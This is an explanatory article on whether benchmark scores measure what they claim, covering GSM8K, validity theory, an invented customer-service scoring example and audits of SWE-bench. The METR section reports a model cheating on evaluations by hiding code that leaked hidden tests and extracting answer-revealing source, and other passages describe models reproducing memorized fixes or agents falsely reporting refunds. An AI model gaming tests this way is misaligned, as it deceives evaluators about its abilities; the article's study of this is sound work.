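# Showing that a benchmark metric measures what it claims to, and using weighted scores with care

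## What a benchmark score claims to measure

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers test their systems on the tasks and publish the scores, and others compare them. Most benchmarks are public, so anyone can repeat the test, and benchmarks have become the standard way to track progress in the field. Caban (2026) writes in *Measurement Without Validity* that people also use scores to justify things such as deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance.

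Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics but care little about its score on one particular mathematics benchmark. The ability matters to them because it determines whether the system can file their taxes or price their insurance. Mathematical ability is a construct, a property that the makers of a benchmark want to measure but cannot observe directly. Psychologists face the same problem with intelligence and personality, and most of the vocabulary for dealing with it comes from psychology.

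### From construct to claim: GSM8K

GSM8K is a good example because it is simple and its makers documented most of what they did. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced this OpenAI dataset of about 8,500 school math word problems, 1,000 of them set aside for testing. A typical problem asks how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. Solutions take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. The makers thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

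GSM8K illustrates the chain from construct to tasks to metric to claim. Its makers call the construct "informal reasoning ability", while *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which uses GSM8K as a worked example, calls it multi-step mathematical reasoning. The tasks are word problems. The metric, meaning the rule that turns a system's behaviour into a number, is exact match. An answer earns a point only if its final number equals the stored one, and the score is the share of points earned. The claim is usually some version of "this model scored 95%, so it is good at mathematical reasoning".

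Something can go wrong at every link. The tasks don't match the construct in scope. The problems need no concept beyond early algebra, so they cover only a small part of mathematics. They also require more than mathematics, since Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to interpreting the question properly.

Exact match ignores the working, and Cobbe and colleagues concede that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. The stored answer can also be wrong, or the question can have no answer. Cobbe and colleagues had contractors re-solve the problems, then repaired or discarded those that produced disagreement, but still found disagreement on 1.7% of a smaller sample afterwards. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, reviewed 300 GSM8K problems and discarded 26, including an inconsistent one in which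 a farmer has ten stalls at the start and twenty by the end. The share of bad questions was larger than the share that leading models were getting wrong at the time, although some of the models' mistakes were real.

A high score may not support the claim made for it, because the model may have met the test problems, or near copies, during training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on new problems resembling those in GSM8K and found that some lost up to 8% in accuracy, while the leading models lost little or nothing. Other researchers found that adding one clause to a problem could cut accuracy by as much as 65%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) later tested variations of 100 GSM8K problems and found that the stronger models largely coped with changes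 of format and phrasing. Only GPT-4o mini, a small and older model, collapsed when the text contained distractions. It was fair to suspect that models merely recite GSM8K, and it still is for some of them, but these results weaken that suspicion as a general criticism of the strongest models.

By early 2025, leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, and some developers had stopped reporting it. The benchmark had saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point where the top models score near the ceiling and their scores no longer separate them statistically. It found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, and it remarks that a saturated benchmark's task can be considered solved if the benchmark was valid. That inference looks sound for grade-school word problems, apart from the faulty questions, but it does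 not extend to mathematical reasoning in general. Bean and colleagues similarly judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, and ask for more clarity where readers stretch the result to logical reasoning. Because the same score can support a modest claim much better than an ambitious one, validity belongs to an argument about the score rather than to the benchmark itself.

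### Construct validity and the evidence for it

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, stress that it is a matter of degree rather than simply present or absent. A measure can fall short by covering too little of the construct or by also picking up something else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the standard names for these faults, construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. GSM8K, read as a test of mathematical reasoning, has some of both. It contains no advanced mathematics, and part of the variation in its scores comes from reading skill and memory.

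The evidence comes in several kinds, which Caban and Jacobs and Wallach define in much the same way:

- **Content evidence** shows that the tasks cover the whole construct and not only the part that is easy to score.
- **Convergent evidence** shows that scores rise and fall together with other, already trusted measures of the same construct.
- **Discriminant evidence** shows that scores do not track measures of things unrelated to the construct.
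- **Criterion evidence** shows that scores agree with some outcome outside the test, either now or later, such as how well the system performs in actual use.

Some disciplines separate content and criterion validity from construct validity, and use "construct validity" only for the remaining kinds. The broader usage, in which the term covers all four kinds, is convenient for benchmarks because a reader who wants to know whether a score means what its publishers suggest will want all four.

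Correlations between scores can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure nobody has validated gives a false sense of security. In their example of software that predicts reoffending, a score built on arrest records would agree with other scores built on arrest records, but all of them would miss the crimes that led to no arrest. Correlations between language model benchmarks can also reflect model size. Kearns fitted the statistical models that psychologists use for human abilities to a large collection of benchmark results, and the dominant "ability" appeared to be a proxy for the language models' size. So two mathematics benchmarks may correlate simply because larger models do better on both, and a benchmark of legal trivia would probably correlate with them for the same reason.

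Validity differs from reliability, which is whether measuring the same input again gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of a New York teacher with 26 years of experience whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness rated at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the ratings are of little use for any claim about him.

A score can be stable without measuring what it claims to. Caban cites a study of ten benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. That agent would presumably pass them again if the scoring were repeated. Using human raters doesn't prevent this problem, because, as Caban points out, a panel can agree perfectly about a distorted input. The word "reliability" can also mislead. Vendrow and colleagues use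 it to mean that a model gets easy questions right practically every time, which is a property of the model and not of the measurement.

### How much evidence benchmark papers offer

In a review published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers supply evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for machine learning and 2020 to 2024 for language processing. A keyword search for papers on benchmarks and language models narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini then cut them to 522 by screening titles and abstracts. In a check on 50 papers, GPT-4o mini wrongly dropped one of the nine that a human would have kept and wrongly kept two others. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then screened the 522 by hand and kept 445.

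For each paper a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about the construct, the tasks, the metric and the claims, and a second reviewer mapped the answers onto a simplified list for counting. The main results were these:

| What the reviewers looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what it sets out to measure | 78.2% of papers |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of the definitions given |
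| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of papers |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% of papers |

A construct is "contested" if it has many rival definitions or no clear one; "harmlessness" is a typical example. The 16.0% figure is the most damaging for leaderboard readers, because without an uncertainty estimate they cannot tell a narrow lead from luck.

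The 53.4% figure somewhat overstates how well the field validates its benchmarks. The questionnaire asked whether authors addressed the validity of their own benchmark, and a suggestion that the design better captured what users want could count as evidence. More demanding kinds of evidence were less common. Some 35.2% of papers compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, which could provide convergent evidence. The review also reports that 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, which comes closest to criterion evidence. But the counts in its appendix show that only 23 papers compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. In 119 cases, the reviewers simply judged the benchmark itself to be realistic.

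How far can one trust these numbers? The review stops at papers from 2024. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and some influential ones appear that way. Then there is the matter of agreement between reviewers. Two people independently coded 46 of the papers, and Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic that subtracts what guessing would produce. If two reviewers give the same answer on a share p of papers, and the question has k possible answers, the statistic is

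(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The mean over 30 questions was 0.524, which the authors call moderate.

Agreement varied widely around the mean, and it was below average on the questions behind the headline figures. It was 0.317 on whether a definition is contested, with the two reviewers giving the same answer on just under half the papers. It was 0.305 on whether a paper offers evidence of validity, and 0.073, barely better than chance, on whether the paper defines its construct at all. The published agreement figures do not include the question about statistical tests, though reviewers ought to agree more easily on whether an error bar is present than on whether a concept is clear. It seems safest to read both 47.8% and 53.4% as "about half", which is still a poor result for a field that treats scores as findings.

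There is little evidence that the problem has gone away. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation from 2022 to 2026 and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. He picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion is not a reliable estimate for the field as a whole.

### An invented example: three customer-service agents

GSM8K yields one number in an obvious way. Many benchmarks do not, because the construct has parts; in the review by Bean and colleagues, 61.2% of papers described theirs as made up of several elements. Customer service is an example. Suppose that a team builds a benchmark for agents that deal with a shop's customers, look up orders and issue refunds. What the team cares about is something like "good customer service", which nobody can observe directly. So it records three components, that is, separate measures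 that it will combine into a single score:

- **Task completion** is the share of cases in which the agent resolves the customer's request.
- **Rule compliance** is the share of cases in which the agent breaks none of the shop's written rules, for example on refund limits or identity checks.
- **Efficiency** is a figure between 0 and 1 that rises as the agent needs fewer steps.

The team then has to produce a ranking. It reasons that getting the job done matters most, that keeping to the rules comes next and that speed matters least, and it settles on

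score = 0.5 × task completion + 0.3 × rule compliance + 0.2 × efficiency.

A composite score is a single number computed from several components. This score is also a heuristic score, because the team chose the weights by judgement and has not tested them. The results for systems P, Q and R are as follows.

| System | Task completion | Rule compliance | Efficiency | Heuristic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
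| P | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.790 |
| R | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.780 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.775 |

P's score, for instance, is 0.450 + 0.180 + 0.160. All the figures are invented.

A reader who sees only the last column could easily conclude that P gives the best customer service, R the second best and Q the worst, and that a shop choosing among them should pick P. A more cautious reader might notice that the top and bottom scores differ by only 0.015 and conclude that the three are about equally good.

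The other columns make both conclusions look doubtful. P resolves nine requests in ten but breaks a rule in four cases out of ten, so in at least three cases out of ten it must have both resolved the request and broken a rule. Q breaks a rule in only one case out of twenty but leaves almost a third of its customers without a resolution. With other weights, the formula might well rank the two differently. P may be the best of the three agents, but the only reason the team has given so far is the formula, and it has given no evidence that the formula measures good customer service.

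## Stating the claim that the score must support

The customer-service benchmark's team has a formula and a ranking but has not written down what they mean. Before looking for evidence, the team needs to state what the score means, such as "an agent with a higher score gives better customer service", and what decision it will inform, such as "the shop will deploy the agent with the highest score". A reader could accept the first statement and still reject the second, because the agent that gives the best service may also cost the most.

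### How psychologists came to validate claims

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with tests of qualities, such as anxiety, for which no fully adequate measure exists. Suppose that scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A researcher who only wants to predict sweating needs only that correlation and a description of the experiment. Once the researcher claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations become possible, such as that it measures academic ambition. If it does, its scores should relate differently to sweating caused by a threat of losing money, and they should correlate with the students' career aims.

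Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to choose between such explanations by spelling out the theory around the construct. They called this theory a nomological network, a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The laws yield predictions, and a failed prediction casts doubt on either the theory or the interpretation of the test. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", since the same test can support one inference and fail to support another. They asked the author of a test manual to state three things that are still a good minimum for a benchmark paper: the proposed interpretation, how well the author believes the evidence supports it, and the evidence and reasoning behind that belief.

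Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objected to the traditional division into content, criterion and construct validity, as though any of them could stand in for the others, because he thought it neglected the values implied by a score's interpretation and the social effects of using the score. Messick (1990) defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on a score. According to Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Messick (1995) drew on consequences as well as on the more familiar kinds of evidence. On this view, developers' building agents that hurry customers off the line in response to the customer-service score would affect the score's validity.

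In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) proposes that anyone who wants to use a score should first write an argument that leads from the test answers to the score's interpretation and use, listing every inference and assumption. Kane calls this the interpretation/use argument. Validation then means checking whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible. More ambitious claims require more inferences and therefore more evidence.

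The joint testing standards of three American educational and psychological associations now define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of test scores for their proposed uses. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, considers it progress that this definition treats interpretation and use as a single idea. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, thinks that the two are incompatible concerns and that using one word for both has held back theory and practice. Benchmark makers can leave this dispute unsettled and state what a score means separately from the decision it is meant to inform, so that readers can see which of them the evidence supports.

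### Settling the definition

"Good customer service", "reasoning" and "safety" mean different things to different people. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises an approach to this problem from Wallach and colleagues (2025). The approach starts with the background concept, the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term. For example, software engineers may care about mathematical ability because they need accurate results in a particular application, whereas cognitive scientists may want to compare it with human thinking. Benchmark makers choose one clear definition for their purpose, called the systematised concept. They then design the measurement instrument, which consists of the benchmark's tasks and metric, and use it to produce measurements.

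Researchers need to choose a definition first because they will check the instrument against it. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about aggressiveness. If one psychologist means open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it does not.

Suppose the team defines good customer service as resolving what the customer asked for, within the shop's written rules and without needless steps. This definition leaves unclear how to score an agent that resolves a complaint by paying a refund above the limit. The breach might count against the agent but still leave it credit for satisfying the customer, or it might make the whole case a failure. The weighted formula only makes sense on the first, more lenient reading, because an agent earns its points for task completion whether or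 not it broke a rule. The team decides to keep that reading and writes it down.

Next it lists what it does not test: customers who write in languages other than English, customers who try to trick the agent, and whether the agent is polite. A shop that cares about any of these will need other evidence.

The list should also cover uses. For example, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) introduces an 18-item benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a language model can tell a command from a quotation of one. Its stated purpose is to diagnose faulty items, unclear grading rules, disagreements between graders and the behaviour of particular models. It rules out certifying a model for deployment, ranking vendors and computing a general safety score. A reader who wants the benchmark for any of these excluded uses at least knows that the evidence is missing.

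### Writing out the inferences

Once the definition is set, the argument can be written in four steps. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts Kane's method to benchmarks and borrows his comparison of inferences to the spans of a bridge, because one failed inference may be enough to defeat the conclusion. For each inference, the benchmark's developers should write down what they assume and what finding would make them give it up.

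The argument starts with the inference from observed answers to a score, which assumes that the scoring rule gives credit for what the definition counts as good. Freiesleben and Zezulka show how this assumption can fail with ImageNet, an image recognition contest that counted an answer as correct if the stored label was among a model's five guesses. A model could label a picture of a miniature schnauzer as "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" and get full marks. Another could guess two other kinds of schnauzer, correctly name objects in the background, and get no marks. Enough cases like these would make the inference invalid.

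The next inference runs from the score to the wider range of tasks that the test cases represent. In the notation of machine learning, if a system f gives the answer f(xᵢ) to case xᵢ, whose correct answer is yᵢ, and ℓ measures the error, then the average over n test cases,

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

serves as an estimate of the expected error on a new case of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify this. The test data must be independent of the system, the cases must be independent draws from one and the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. The conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and weaker versions often do. Copies of the test problems in the training data would violate the independence condition, which is why they were such a worry with GSM8K.

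The next inference is from those tasks to real use. It assumes that performance holds up in a new setting, but even small changes can hurt it. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, although their ranking stayed the same. For an agent that will deal with real customers, the obvious evidence against this inference would be a trial in which it does much worse than on the benchmark.

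The final step is from performance in use to a decision, and Freiesleben and Zezulka take three conditions for it from Kane. The decision rule must reflect what the decision-maker gains and loses, it must be fair across the groups it affects, and it must not have undesirable effects on the wider system, as when schools start teaching to a test. The shop would have reason to drop its rule if, for example, the winning agent wrongly refused refunds to customers who write poor English. Measurement cannot settle how much the shop should care about that compared with a shorter queue.

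After collecting the evidence, the team narrows the claim to what the evidence supports and checks the narrower claim in the same way. Before it sees any results, the team should write down its defeaters, meaning the findings that would count against the claim. Otherwise, a bad result is easy to explain away.

### Does validity belong to the test?

These four inferences don't require a property called "good customer service" to exist inside an agent. Borsboom and colleagues (2004) disagree with Kane that validity can do without such a requirement. They hold that a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores, which makes validity a property of the test. A thermometer would be a valid measure of temperature because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand, whatever people conclude from the reading. On Kane's account,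 only the conclusions drawn from the reading can be valid or invalid. The reading may support the conclusion that a room is warm but not the conclusion that the heating is broken.

Both positions have drawbacks for testing language models. The causal account requires knowledge that researchers mostly lack. Freiesleben and Zezulka say it is still unclear how a language model's "cognition" works and whether it can be compared with human cognition. Kane's account may be too permissive about what words like "reasoning" mean. According to Reynolds, Freiesleben has since argued that it does too little to define such abilities, and that benchmarks for them need a nomological network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described.

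In their joint paper, Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two accounts as complementary. The causal account describes what has to be true for a test to measure something, and Kane's describes how people can justify their conclusions from it. This seems right, but it helps more with some constructs than with others. Mathematical ability could well be something in a model that causes it to answer correctly. Good customer service looks more like a summary of results that a shop wants, and there may be nothing in the agent that corresponds to it. A team that only needs to choose an agent can therefore follow Kane and leave the causal question open. But if a team announces that its model can reason, it is making a claim about what the model is like, and it needs some theory of reasoning to support that claim.

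### When supported inferences fail to join

Kane observed that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds replies that one must first make sure the links form a chain. Reynolds argues that a conclusion can lack support even when each inference has good evidence, because the evidence usually comes from separate studies by different people, and one study's conclusion may not be the next study's starting point.

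The proposed check is to describe the start and end of each inference in the same five respects: the object being evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If the description at the end of one inference differs from the description at the start of the next, someone has to supply evidence that the difference doesn't matter.

Suppose a language model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers who review memos from a legal-research application catch 99% of the invented citations. These results do not show that the reviewed memos are nearly always sound, because neither study measured whether the application finds the relevant precedents. The benchmark supplied the texts, and the reviewers looked only for invented citations. If the application misses a decisive precedent in 20% of requests, a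 fifth of the memos contain a serious defect even though both studies are correct.

These figures are invented, but Reynolds cites a similar real case. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations because they retrieve documents from trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that both companies' tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

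Matching descriptions are not enough either, as the customer-service example can show. Suppose that the shop has its staff check the agents' actions before they take effect, and tries this on 100 cases per agent. P breaks a rule in 40 of them, R in 20 and Q in 5. The staff catch 52 of these 65 breaches, or 80%. Someone who applies that rate to P will expect 8 of its 40 breaches to slip through. But perhaps P defends its breaches so fluently that the staff catch only 27 of them, along with all 25 from Q and R. Then 13 slip through. Both rates are correct, and they come from the same agents and the same cases, but for each agent the right calculation is

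share of cases with an uncaught breach = share of cases with a breach × share of *that agent's* breaches that the staff miss.

The overall miss rate can safely replace the last term only if the staff miss the same share of every agent's breaches. Reynolds gives a more general equation, whose corresponding condition is that the benchmark result adds no information about the final outcome once the quality of the draft is known.

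One could object that "breach" was too coarse a description, and that the five-part check would have worked if the team had distinguished fluent breaches from clumsy ones. Reynolds accepts this, but the team would have had to know that the distinction mattered, and comparing descriptions would not have shown this. A more general objection is that Kane's method already covers all this, since a complete argument would include the assumptions that connect its parts. Reynolds largely concedes this too, and claims only to make those assumptions easier to find, which is a modest but useful contribution. Most of the argument relies on constructed cases, so it shows that joins can fail but not how often they do.

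### The argument for deploying P

The team can now write out what must be true for its data to support the claim "P is the best agent to deploy".

| Inference | What it assumes | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| From the recorded cases to the score (**weakest**) | The records are correct, and the weights reflect how much each component matters to good service | People who know the shop read the transcripts and judge Q's service better than P's |
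| From the score to similar requests | The cases are a large enough and fair sample, and P did not meet them in training | P loses its lead on fresh cases |
| From similar requests to the shop's own customers | Real customers and live order systems behave like those in the test | P loses its lead in a trial at the shop |
| From service to deployment | The agent that serves customers best is still the best choice after the shop counts costs and risks | P's improper refunds cost more than its extra resolved requests are worth |

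The team has no evidence for any of the four, and the first already looks doubtful. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, three more resolved requests in every hundred make up for five more cases with a broken rule, and nobody has asked the shop whether it would accept that trade. P also ranks first only because of efficiency, the component that the team considers least important. On task completion and rule compliance alone, Q has 0.635 points and P has 0.630.

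The shop could avoid most of the argument by running the agents on a sample of its own past requests and judging the results directly. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local test replaces the inference from benchmark to use rather than confirming it. In an invented example, a law firm tests a research assistant on 200 requests of each of two kinds, and will accept serious defects in at most 3% of the memos after lawyers review them. It finds one defective memo on termination clauses, so it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.35%. It finds 18 on notice periods, so it can be equally confident that the rate there is above 5.9%. The firm can rely on the assistant for termination clauses, under the same set-up and review procedure, without deciding whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning.

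If the team has only its benchmark data, it will have to claim less, and what it can safely claim depends on the data. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better than others but not about their exact error rates elsewhere. They find the opposite in the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out. Resampling the test data changed the winner for school grades more than half the time, so the ranking there meant little. But every model did badly, which still supports the claim that such predictions are poor with the data usually available.

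The customer-service team should be wary of such a close ranking. It can still make the narrower claim that, on these cases, Q resolved more requests without breaking a rule than P did. P followed every rule in only 60% of cases, so it resolved at most 60% without breaking a rule. Q failed to resolve 30% and broke a rule in 5%, so it resolved at least 65% without breaking a rule. The claim doesn't depend on the weights and assumes only that the team recorded completion and compliance correctly.

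The shop can't decide which agent to deploy from the narrower claim alone. The claim doesn't even show that Q did best on the test, because by the same reasoning R's result could be anywhere between 58% and 78%. To find out whether Q did best, the team would have to go back to the transcripts and count the cases in which R both resolved the request and kept to the rules.

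## Testing the tasks, the scoring and the scores

The customer-service team can test much of its benchmark while rereading its transcripts, which it has to do anyway. Checking whether the tasks cover the construct requires little more than reading. Checking the scoring requires people who can recognise good work, comparing scores requires results from dozens of systems, and finding out whether the score predicts good service requires a trial with real customers. The team should work in that order, because faulty tasks or scoring would distort later results.

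### What the tasks cover

A benchmark's cases are a sample of all the cases that fall under the construct, so the team needs to compare the mix in its sample with the mix that the shop receives. Suppose that 60 of its 100 cases are questions about orders and 40 are refund requests, while the shop's log shows 30% questions and 70% refunds. P breaks a rule in 6 of the 60 questions but in 34 of the 40 refunds. Q breaks a rule in 1 question and 4 refunds. The compliance that the shop should expect is

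(share of questions in the log × compliance on questions) + (share of refunds in the log × compliance on refunds),

which gives 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.375 for P and about 0.925 for Q. On the benchmark, these figures were 0.60 and 0.95. If completion and efficiency are the same for both kinds of request, the heuristic scores become 0.72 for P and 0.77 for Q, and P is no longer first. A reversal like this counts against the metric, because it means that P owed its lead to the mix of cases the team happened to collect.

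Most benchmark makers don't sample in a way that would protect against this. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed took all their items from whatever datasets were readily available, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Questions taken from convenient sources can have quirks that affect models but not the people they were written for. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME results would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Anyone who knows where the questions came from can spot this fault without running a model.

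Random sampling helps only if the source is good. If the shop's log omits telephone calls, a random draw from the log will omit them too.

Benchmarks can also omit whole topics. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Hallucination made up 61.6% of the relevant coverage and reliability 31.2%. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop other AI systems on its own. A "safety score" averaged over all these benchmarks would therefore not measure some of the risks that worry safety researchers most.

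### Credit for correct work

A scoring rule can refuse credit for correct work or give credit for wrong work. Researchers have looked for both faults in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model gets a report of a problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the fix. The model writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and a program runs tests on it that the model has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and should now pass, while others check that the patch has not broken anything else. A patch earns credit only if it passes all of them. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older tasks and throwing out the faulty ones.

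OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. They were not a random sample. OpenAI picked the tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests insisted on details that the description did not mention. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working patch that used another name would fail.
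- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions. One task described a single bug, but the original fix had dealt with three, and the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks that the engineers reviewed, and they did not review the other 362. The 82 faulty tasks they found are 16.4% of the full 500, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that the research institute Epoch AI once estimated.

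OpenAI's audit left out the tasks that o3 reliably passed, which also limited the faults it could find. Most unfairly strict tests should still turn up among o3's failures, because they make models fail. But the audit could miss tests that let wrong patches through, since those help models pass.

If 82 tasks are close to impossible, a model that relies only on the information in the task can't score much above 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. A model can score higher by reproducing memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, and correctly named the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about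 each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

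That figure mixes the two kinds of fault. The engineers thought the main problem with 9.4% of all tasks was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The agents thought so for 4.1%. With those tasks left out of the broken count, the engineers found 24.7% of the benchmark broken and the agents found 23.3%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The rough agreement is useful because OpenAI examined only the tasks its filter had flagged.

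These figures also imply that models pass broken tasks. If a model passes 80.3% of the tasks and 27.4% are broken, at least 7.7% of the tasks must be both broken and passed, or 14.4% using the engineers' count of broken tasks. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes. Others may be lucky guesses or answers the model had already seen. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

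The customer-service team should therefore reread passes as well as failures, separately for each agent. Suppose that shop staff reread 20 of the 90 requests that P is recorded as having resolved, and find 4 in which P told the customer it had issued a refund but hadn't. They find no such errors in 20 of Q's 70 recorded passes. P's true count is then probably nearer 72 than 90, which is about level with Q's. With only 20 of P's transcripts reread, its count could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 85. But an error that favours one agent is evidence against the metric, so the team has to reread the rest.

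### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

Even when evaluators can see exactly what a model did, they may not know how to score it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

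By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts:

| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
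|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all; it discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement, and all three rules have drawbacks. The usual rule shows what the model achieves by permitted means, but a model that cheated might have been able to do the work without cheating. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and there were few of those to begin with. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

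METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

An agent in the customer-service benchmark could cheat too, for example by closing a difficult request so that the system records it as resolved. The team should decide how to score such cases before seeing the results, then also publish the ranking under other reasonable rules. If the ranking changes between rules, the metric does not support a claim about which agent is best until someone has justified one of the rules.

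### What single items reveal

Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench by studying tasks one at a time, which is slow. They can use records of which systems passed which items to choose which tasks to study first. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run produces such records and that evaluators usually discard them after computing the average. The paper introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items.

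The simplest statistics for an item are its difficulty and its discrimination. Difficulty can be measured as the share of systems that fail the item. Discrimination is how well the item separates stronger systems from weaker ones, and it is often measured as the correlation between passing the item and the score on all the other items. If most weak systems pass an item and most strong ones fail it, the correlation is negative, and the most likely explanation is a wrong answer key or a misleading question.

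Item response theory, a branch of psychological testing, replaces these counts with a curve. In a common version, a system with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates abilities near b, and c is the chance of guessing right. For a question with four options, c is 0.25, so a system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The usual form of the model assumes that the answers depend on a single ability, and evaluators need to check this assumption before relying on the model.

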